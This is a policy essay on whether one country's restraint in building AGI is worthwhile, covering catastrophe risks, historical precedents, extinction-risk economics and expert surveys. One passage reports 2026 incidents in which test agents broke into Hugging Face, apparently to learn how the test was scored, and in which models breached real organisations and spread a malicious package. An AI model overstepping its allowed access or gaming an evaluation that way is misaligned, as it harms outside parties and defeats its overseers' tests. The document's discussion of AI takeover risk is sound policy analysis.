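If AGI is possible and very unlikely to kill everyone, a country that refuses to build it gives up a great deal and gains only protection from lesser harms. Opponents of restraint doubt that it gains even that much, arguing that the remaining harms are modest or that a rival would cause them anyway.

### Dangers that obedient AGI would leave

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one of them, a takeover by AGI with aims of its own, requires AI that disobeys people. In the other four, every system might do exactly what its user asked:

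- A person, company or government uses AGI to seize power or to kill on a huge scale.
- A government starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- AI causes one disruption after another, each of which leaves institutions less able to cope with the next, until they collapse.
- Firms and governments keep handing decisions to AI because their competitors do, until people no longer control what happens.

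They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. In an invented example, five independent dangers of 2 per cent each give a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Making AGI perfectly obedient would remove one danger and lower that chance only to 7.8 per cent. The reduction might be even smaller, because they also suggest that catastrophic misuse could become more likely if AGI were easy to control.

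Nobody knows the real probabilities of these dangers, and they could all be far below 2 per cent. But a low risk of extinction does not imply that they are low. A country that gets through the first few years safely could still face each danger again with a later, more powerful system.

The list leaves out two other harms because they are too small to count as catastrophes of this kind, though they are much more likely. One is job loss, which reaches nearly a fifth of cognitive workers in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The other is accidents with autonomous agents, several of which have already happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem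 to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

### Which harms would only move elsewhere

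Accidents are the harm that one country can reduce most directly. If OpenAI had not been running that test, no Chinese swarm would have attacked Hugging Face instead. Chinese companies may have similar accidents once their models are as capable, but American restraint would not cause them. Some accidents would happen abroad instead if customers replaced American agents with foreign ones, but these two incidents could not have, because both happened while the developers were testing their own models.

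A rival has less reason to launch a preventive war against a country that is visibly not building AGI. But if the rival carries on and gets ahead, the country that held back may be tempted to attack instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible if a government can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Restraint by one country would therefore do more to prevent war if the rival could make that promise credibly, or if neither country expected to get far ahead.

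Misuse by criminals or terrorists depends on the best model they can get. If American companies stopped improving their models today, Chinese companies would probably reach the same level in 6.5 to 13 months, according to Institute for Progress figures. An American freeze could therefore delay a new tool for misuse by about that long, and banks and hospitals could use the time to repair their software. But many Chinese models are open-weight, and nobody can monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. Misuse could therefore be harder to stop if the first model able to help with a serious attack came from a Chinese company instead of an American one.

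The same limit applies to job loss. A slowdown at the American frontier would postpone most redundancies by months, because employers who want to replace staff can use foreign models, while retraining for a new occupation often takes years. A law on how employers use AI would protect workers for longer, but it would raise costs for firms that compete with foreign ones. Governments can also use the income that AI produces to compensate people who lose their jobs, a remedy they lack for war or terrorism.

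A gradual loss of control depends more on adoption than on who leads. If a bank lets AI approve loans because its competitors do, a national law can restrain all domestic banks at once, leaving only foreign competition. The law would protect people at home even if other countries did nothing. Slower development would help mainly by giving legislators time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democratic debate, legislation and cultural change take time however fast AI improves, and that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If racing doubles the speed of progress, institutions have half as long to adjust to each generation of models.

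### How large the gain would have to be

One country's restraint can therefore prevent some harm, but the harm has to be large to justify the cost. If Arnon's forecast of AI's benefits is right, a one-year pause in improving AI would cost the United States about 1.4 per cent of one year's GDP, or roughly $430 billion. If Amodei's botnet did $300 billion of damage, even a pause certain to prevent it would cost more than it saved.

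The result is different for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, the threshold Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. Suppose a pause reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, after subtracting any risk that moved abroad. It would save 100,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, roughly what American regulators are willing to spend to prevent a death, the benefit would be $1 trillion, more than twice the cost.

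But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the catastrophe struck all countries equally and Washington counted only American deaths, the benefit would fall to about $40 billion, less than a tenth of the cost. AGI could also make the pause much more expensive. If it raised growth to 15 per cent a year, a year's delay would cost about $35 trillion over a decade. To justify that cost, the pause would have to reduce the chance of the catastrophe by about 3.5 percentage points, even if every life counted equally.

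These sums leave out whatever the country loses by falling behind, which would raise the cost further. So the claim that restraint gains little is right about job loss and accidents on the scale of those in 2026, but wrong if restraint noticeably reduces the chance of a war or an attack that kills tens of millions, at least for anyone who cares about people in other countries.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

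Many people would accept those sums and still see no point in restraint, because they expect someone else to build whatever their country refuses to. If they are right, the harm happens anyway and the country loses the benefits.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The essay starts with a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but takes the job because another qualified person otherwise would. Glover's first reaction is that this argument would excuse almost anything, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he thinks people who judge actions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

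Glover rejects one popular answer, which is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. He says that a proper test must describe the whole situation, including the fact that someone else would take the job. On that description, little would change if every scientist who was certain to be replaced accepted such work. Ignoring how others behave can be dangerous. Glover imagines a state, in a balance of terror with its enemies, that disarms because it would be good if every state did. If it is the only one to disarm, its enemies may destroy it.

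Glover finds it more promising to look at the other effects of refusing. The scientist who turns down the job can do useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle can also make the work less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers may still have little to gain by refusing. But Glover notes that if someone like Bertrand Russell had broken with the majority, it could have mattered a great deal. In AI, the United States is in Russell's position. Its refusal to build AGI would be news everywhere, whereas few people would notice the same promise from a country without a frontier laboratory.

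Such effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, and so gains more. He warns that we rarely know how many people it takes to start a spiral or how fast it will go. One country's restraint might start a spiral of caution or have no effect.

Some people would refuse to build AGI whatever the consequences. Glover discusses the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this but doubts that it is a good rule for making decisions, because others may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. A government that refused to build AGI on this principle would leave its citizens to suffer if the rival used AGI against them.

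The comparison with the scientist also fails in a way that favours restraint. A weapons laboratory with one vacancy will hire one person, so a scientist who refuses the job changes only who does the work. AI development has no fixed number of places. China is already building AI, and it would not need to build twice as much if the United States stopped. Whether another builder would cause the same harm therefore depends on the kind of harm. If an attack requires only one openly available model, another builder could supply it, but if every project adds its own accidents, stopping one project reduces the total.

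Glover has a principle for harms that add up in this way, which he illustrates with 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, he clearly harms one villager. If each instead takes a single bean from every plate, no villager would notice any one bandit's theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the essay, records a student's objection that someone's share can be too small to make the act wrong. That is a fair point about one driver's share of a city's pollution, but a poor excuse for the United States, which does a large share of the world's frontier development.

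### Whether a rival would follow

A country's restraint would prevent more harm if it led others to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely heavily on this possibility. After they lower the value of racing alone to 3, their payoff table also gives each side 3 if neither races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. With these payoffs, racing is better for a country if its rival races and makes no difference if the rival holds back. So restraint benefits a country only if it makes the rival less likely to race.

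Although the numbers are only a ranking, they can illustrate how much influence is needed. Let *r* be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and *s* the chance that it races if the country races. Holding back is then worth 3 − 3*r* and racing is worth 3 − 2*s*, so

*restraint is better if s > 1.5r*

If there is a 40 per cent chance that China races even when the United States holds back, restraint is better only if American racing would raise that chance above 60 per cent. If the chance is already more than two-thirds, American racing cannot raise it enough to make restraint better. The condition is stricter when catastrophe is unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. If it were still 2, restraint would be better only if China were more than three times as likely to race when the United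 States races as when it holds back.

They think a country that races does influence its rival, by convincing it that it must race too. They also argue that no true race has started, and point out that governments have invested little in frontier AI, researchers still move between countries, and many leading models are open-weight. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that public evidence did not support the view that China was racing to AGI. That was the situation in 2025. Since then, American companies have become more secretive and Washington has tightened its chip controls. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that scenario unrealistic.

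Grace offers historical reasons to expect restraint to spread. She lists technologies she thinks are valuable but that people have developed or used much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, fracking, and nuclear and biological weapons. Another is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Researchers who had begun to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to a moratorium and then to lasting guidelines. Grace bases her point about similar caution in different cultures on this list, and she stresses that such coordination doesn't need a formal agreement.

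Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist calls it misleading to say that nobody can stop an innovation once work on it has begun.

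The list refutes the idea that countries always build what they can. It is weaker evidence that rivals would also hold back, because Grace chose examples of restraint and doesn't count the technologies that nobody managed to stop. Few of the items would have given one great power a quick advantage over another, and she herself wonders whether biological and chemical weapons are useful at all. Restraint also doesn't always spread. France and Germany restricted fracking, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of natural gas.

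Four cases show in more detail what happened after one country held back. The main rival formally did the same in only one of them, and it then cheated.

### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. The United States then destroyed its stockpile. It gave up little militarily, because American officers had long doubted that weapons as unpredictable as germs could compete with conventional explosives, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

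The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. It then secretly built a far larger programme than the one the Americans had given up. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a leading scientist in the programme who emigrated in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work too.

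The United States seems to have lost nothing by giving up these weapons, since no state later attacked it with them. It also gained a treaty that more than 180 countries have joined. It is uncertain how much Nixon contributed to the treaty, because Britain had proposed a ban before he acted. Most governments had no such weapons, so they gave up little by joining.

The Soviet response is the closest of these precedents to what Bessent fears from China, a rival that benefits from American restraint while pretending to share it. AI is a harder case in one respect, because frontier AI is far more useful than anthrax, so cheating would be more tempting and the country that kept its word would have more to lose. But cheating should be easier to detect. The Convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, whereas the data centres that train frontier models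 are huge and use a great deal of electricity. If Alibek is right that disbelief in American restraint helped to keep the Soviet programme going, the United States would have to let China check that it had slowed down.

### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In the 1960s, the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were building Concorde, the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144, and supporters of the Boeing project warned that the United States would lose its leadership in aviation. Congress ended the funding in March 1971 anyway, because of the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere.

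Neither rival gave up its own supersonic airliner, and both regretted it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered its development costs. Airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft, so the American forecasts of demand were probably just as wrong. Workers in Seattle lost their jobs, but the United States kept its lead in slower airliners, which airlines did buy.

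The case of supersonic travel is encouraging for anyone who thinks that no path to AGI exists, because giving up the lead in a race to a worthless goal saves money. It is much less relevant if AGI works. Supersonic travel was a luxury for a few wealthy passengers, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI. AI could also help design its successors, which a faster airliner can't do.

The United States set a more useful precedent in 1973, when it banned civil supersonic flights over land and closed most American routes to Concorde. A country with a large market can make a technology less profitable for its rivals without building it. Washington could similarly bar companies from selling AI in the United States unless they met certain safety standards. Chinese companies that wanted American customers would then have a reason to meet the standards too, but the rule would have no effect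 on a military project.

### Stem cells, 2001

The effects of American restraint are easier to measure in research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists obtain them by destroying human embryos, which many Americans consider wrong. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private, state or local money to work on new ones.

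Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from citations. They compared how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 early papers on these cells and 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Research on RNA interference began in the same year and faced no restriction. After the decision, American stem-cell research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at leading universities recovered almost completely because they could find other money. Those who worked with foreign partners were also less affected.

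Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and, by contrast, found no significant loss for the United States overall. The table shows the share of papers with authors in each group of countries, up to 2010.

| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
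|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results are compatible. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the field's first five years, when the American shortfall was worst, so a large early loss would hardly affect the total. Both studies describe a short delay followed by a recovery.

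The recovery happened because American states and foreign scientists made up for the missing federal support. States provided $250 million for the research in 2007 alone, and California produced 30 per cent of American papers. Almost 30 per cent of papers by American scientists had foreign co-authors. Bush had specifically declined to fund the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho which found that the American share of that work fell, while scientists in countries with flexible rules did more. Somebody who objected to destroying embryos would have gained little, because much of the work had moved elsewhere.

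Other governments did not follow the American example. Furman and colleagues report that few made radical policy changes at the time, and that Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment, hoping to get ahead. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field. Chinese AI companies could easily see an American slowdown as a similar opportunity.

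The policy was milder than most proposals for AI. It withheld public money, which funds very little frontier AI, and left private laboratories free to continue. A legal limit on computing power would be more like the tight rules in Germany and Japan, which each had only 4 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 7 and 10 per cent of those on RNA interference. Their scientists may also have been less interested in the field, but the figures suggest that strict limits set a country back much more than a partial loss of funding. American biologists also had time to catch up after two or three poor years. A country that lost two or three years in AI might not be able to catch up if AI begins to speed up its own development.

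### Germany's nuclear power stations, 2011

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They used hourly records from power stations to work out which stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

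In a study published in 2022, researchers put the cost of Germany's nuclear closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €40 to €100 per person. An earlier version of the study gave a higher figure of $12 billion. In both versions, most of the cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution, which the earlier one put at about 1,100 a year. The researchers concluded that the closures could be worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger or cost of nuclear accidents.

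Few other countries followed Germany in phasing out nuclear power. Italy voted against a return to nuclear power in 2011, and Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors, but both were reacting to Fukushima at least as much as to Germany's decision. France kept most of its reactors, China built many more, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

Germany stopped using nuclear power, a technology that already worked, so its experience is a better guide to banning AI in hospitals than to slowing the development of new models. A hospital that stopped using AI to read scans would go back to a method that misses more cancers, just as Germany went back to coal. Slowing the development of new models leaves existing AI in place and avoids most of that harm. But it can also lead to a worse substitute if customers who want the newest models turn to foreign ones with weaker safeguards. A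 government that slows its own companies would therefore need to apply its safety rules to imported models too, and even then it could not stop people from downloading an open-weight model and running it privately.

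## How much extinction risk changes the answer

Economists judged Germany's nuclear closures by comparing the deaths from coal with the danger of another accident. Weighing benefits against risks is harder for AI that could kill everyone, because extinction would also end every benefit people hoped to gain. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, suggested a way to do it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

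### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones imagines that society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g*, and kills everyone with probability *δ*. To put the two in the same units, he uses *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American figure for the value of a life is $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

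*δ × v ≤ g*

A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent, society should run it at that risk. A 2 per cent risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent, so society should switch the AI off at once. If AI adds less growth, the tolerable risk falls in proportion.

| Growth that AI adds each year | Highest tolerable extinction risk each year |
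|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 2.5% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.017% |

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 or 5 per cent growth, compared with about 2 per cent without AI, belongs in the second row. Acemoglu's forecast is close to the last row, so someone who agrees with him should tolerate a yearly risk of only about one in 6,000. But AI that adds so little growth would probably be too weak to kill everyone, and Jones expects large benefits and large dangers to come together.

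Even at a 1 per cent risk, Jones's society eventually stops, because people have more to lose as they get richer. How soon it stops depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. When *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. The table gives Jones's results for 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk.

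| *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

People with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With *γ* at 2, an average American today is already at 6, by Jones's figures, on a scale where infinite wealth would be 7, and so has little to gain from gambling. Jones finds *γ* values of 1 or below unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption.

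People also differ in how much risk they should accept. By the same formula with *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should tolerate a 4 per cent yearly risk for 10 per cent growth, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average American. People in China consume much less on average than Americans, so the Chinese government could reasonably accept more risk than the US government even if both agreed on the facts. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also warned that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

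The simple model exaggerates the case for AI because it assumes that the economy doesn't grow without it. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model by adding ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In one version, this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and in another, the best choice becomes not to use the AI at all.

### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and gives society a single choice, to adopt AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, or never to adopt it. He calculates the highest risk worth taking in two separate cases, one where AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and one where it makes consumption infinite at once. He also considers AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

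| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more extinction risk than 10 per cent growth does, but doubling the length of life justifies about six times as much. This is because extra years don't lose value in the model the way extra money does. By Jones's formula, AI that halved the death rate but added no growth would still be worth an extinction risk of about 26 per cent.

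These high figures depend on the assumption that society must choose between AI now and never. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 50 years anyway, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the tolerable risk would be much lower. Jones also leaves out safety research, and he says it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling.

### Counting only people alive today

Nick Bostrom accepts much higher risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), mainly because he considers only people who are already alive. Philosophers call this approach person-affecting. An impersonal approach also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom's position surprised many of his readers, since his earlier work had made extinction risk a central concern of people who think about the far future.

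Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, accidents and other causes would still kill about one person in 1,400 each year, so people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Building it raises life expectancy if

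*(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true of any risk below about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now. If AI neither lengthened nor improved lives, no risk would be worth taking.

Few people who want to slow AI down want to stop it for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long to delay its launch if safety improves with time. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. If the extinction risk is only 1 per cent, more people would die during a year's delay than the delay could be expected to save. He therefore recommends launching immediately when the risk is low, or after a couple of months if safety improves exceptionally fast. When the risk starts higher, the best delay is usually a few years. For example, if a year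 of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent.

The assumption that 2.5 per cent of people die each year overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The share would rise as today's population aged, but for a delay of a few years the lower figure is more accurate. With 0.75 per cent, the same safety work would be worth waiting for until the risk had fallen to about 7 per cent.

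People's interests also conflict. Someone who is old or gravely ill might not survive a delay. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in any year, so they should wait another year for even a small improvement in safety. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the poor and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

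His more detailed models favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best pause is then often a few months or a few years. He thinks waiting as long as 50 years might make sense if medicine seemed likely to slow ageing soon without AGI. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says other important factors would affect the best date.

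### Counting future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects to all of this. He criticises Bostrom for publishing an analysis that covers only existing people and leaving future generations for later work. He also denies that the analysis describes what existing people want. Many care about what happens after they die, and Häggström thinks most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

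His point about consent is strong when the risk is high but harder to apply to smaller risks, since governments have never asked the world to vote on nuclear weapons or research on dangerous viruses. Most people might also refuse a gamble that was in their own interest. But even someone who accepts Bostrom's calculations has to explain why a few companies should be allowed to take the gamble for everyone.

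If only expected years of life matter, a treatment that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be as good as a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of extinction and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would allow such a treatment. Jones acknowledges that his model also equates a 10 per cent chance of extinction with the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and that many people see extinction as worse.

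From an impersonal point of view, extinction is far worse. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. In Jones's model, caring more about the future also lowers the tolerable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives. With *γ* at 2, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, however, caring more about the future raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives too. This again assumes that nobody would ever find the same medicine without AI.

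Some utilitarians who favour faster development reply that AI that killed humanity, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to value that civilisation less than a human one. The main victims would then be people alive now, who also have the most to gain from AI's medical discoveries. These utilitarians also object that counting every possible future person equally makes the interests of the eight billion people alive now almost negligible.

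This reply works only if an AI civilisation would be about as good as a human one on average. If it were worth 99 per cent as much, the loss over a million years would equal 10,000 years of human civilisation. A year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or what they would care about, so an AI civilisation could be worthless, or better than ours. The objection about people alive today is stronger, but a person can give future generations some weight without giving them nearly all of it, as most people who worry about their grandchildren already do.

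### What changes when there is a rival

Neither Jones nor Bostrom includes a rival. Both work out what a single decision-maker should choose for the whole world, whereas a government controls only its own part. For a country with a rival, Jones's rule becomes:

*restraint pays if reduction in yearly risk × v > growth given up*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would add 10 per cent to American growth each year at a 1 per cent risk if both the United States and China built it. If the United States held back but adopted Chinese AI, it might still get 9.5 per cent. Holding back would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If China kept its best systems to itself and American growth fell to 8 per cent, holding back would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.33 points.

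Bostrom's argument also changes, because an American refusal would delay AGI only until China built it. If that took seven months, about 36 million people would die in the meantime, or 0.4 per cent of the world's population. The delay could cause no more deaths than that, even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived. For people alive today, refusing would therefore save lives if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If China slowed down as well, more people would die before AGI arrived, but both countries could spend the extra time on safety. Bostrom warns that a pause could instead push the work towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, which might raise the risk.

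### What experts think the risk is

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay on slowing AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, and about a quarter of them put the chance at 25 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

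Other groups have given very different answers, partly to different questions.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
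| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The tournament figure comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, Hubinger's figure from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and the last two figures from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

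Two smaller polls in the autumn of 2026 found the same disagreement. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic experts, in which three mathematics professors put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate.

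There are good reasons to agree with that last group. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and its method probably missed many at the leading companies. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Researchers in the same survey gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the automation of every occupation a 50 per cent chance only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record in predicting AGI, so nobody can check how reliable they are.

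Some researchers object to the predictions themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily turn the design of a deadly virus into a real one, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests in the same article that AI could persuade people to do the laboratory work, which would weaken Xing's argument. Xing's doubts also concern just one route to extinction.

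Even taken at face value, these estimates don't settle the choice. With *γ* at 2 and 10 per cent growth, Jones would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, or 29 per cent if AI also doubled life expectancy. The tournament's 3 per cent is below both limits, but the survey's 10 per cent is between them, so someone who accepts the survey result has to decide how likely AI is to lengthen lives. The survey's figure for extinction alone would probably be lower. None of these surveys included a question about how much of the risk would disappear if one country held back.

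### When a government does not know which case it is in

A government has to act before it knows whether AGI is possible or how dangerous it would be. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI is unreachable, a 40 per cent chance that AGI is possible with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that AGI is possible with a 20 per cent risk. If AGI is unreachable, trying to build it still brings a benefit of 1 from better ordinary AI. Safe AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it, and not trying is worth zero. *D* is the payoff from extinction, as in the break-even formula. The example leaves out rivals for now.

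| Case | Probability | Value of building if *D* = −90 | Value of building if *D* = −990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to AGI | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| AGI at 1% risk | 40% | 9 | 0 |
| AGI at 20% risk | 10% | −10 | −190 |
| Weighted average | | 3.1 | −18.5 |

Building is worthwhile only if extinction is less than about 22 times as bad as safe AGI is good. The government should build if extinction is nine times as bad, and refuse if it is 99 times as bad. Two people who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about what to do if one of them cares much more about future generations.

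The overall risk of extinction in this example is 2.4 per cent, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the least likely case. Whether a 10 per cent chance of dangerous AGI is enough to make refusing better depends on *D*. With *D* at −90, the chance would have to rise to about 38 per cent, with the increase taken from the no-path case. With *D* at −990, about 0.3 per cent would be enough. Somebody with that view of extinction would have to be almost certain that AGI was safe before building it, and evidence that AGI is probably unreachable or probably safe would not change their mind.

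### The value of waiting

The government could also wait until it knows more. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed in 2023 that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if some of the costs are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, while a country that waits too long can usually still build AGI later. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people who die during the delay will never benefit from AGI, and a country that loses its lead to a rival with decisive AGI may never recover.

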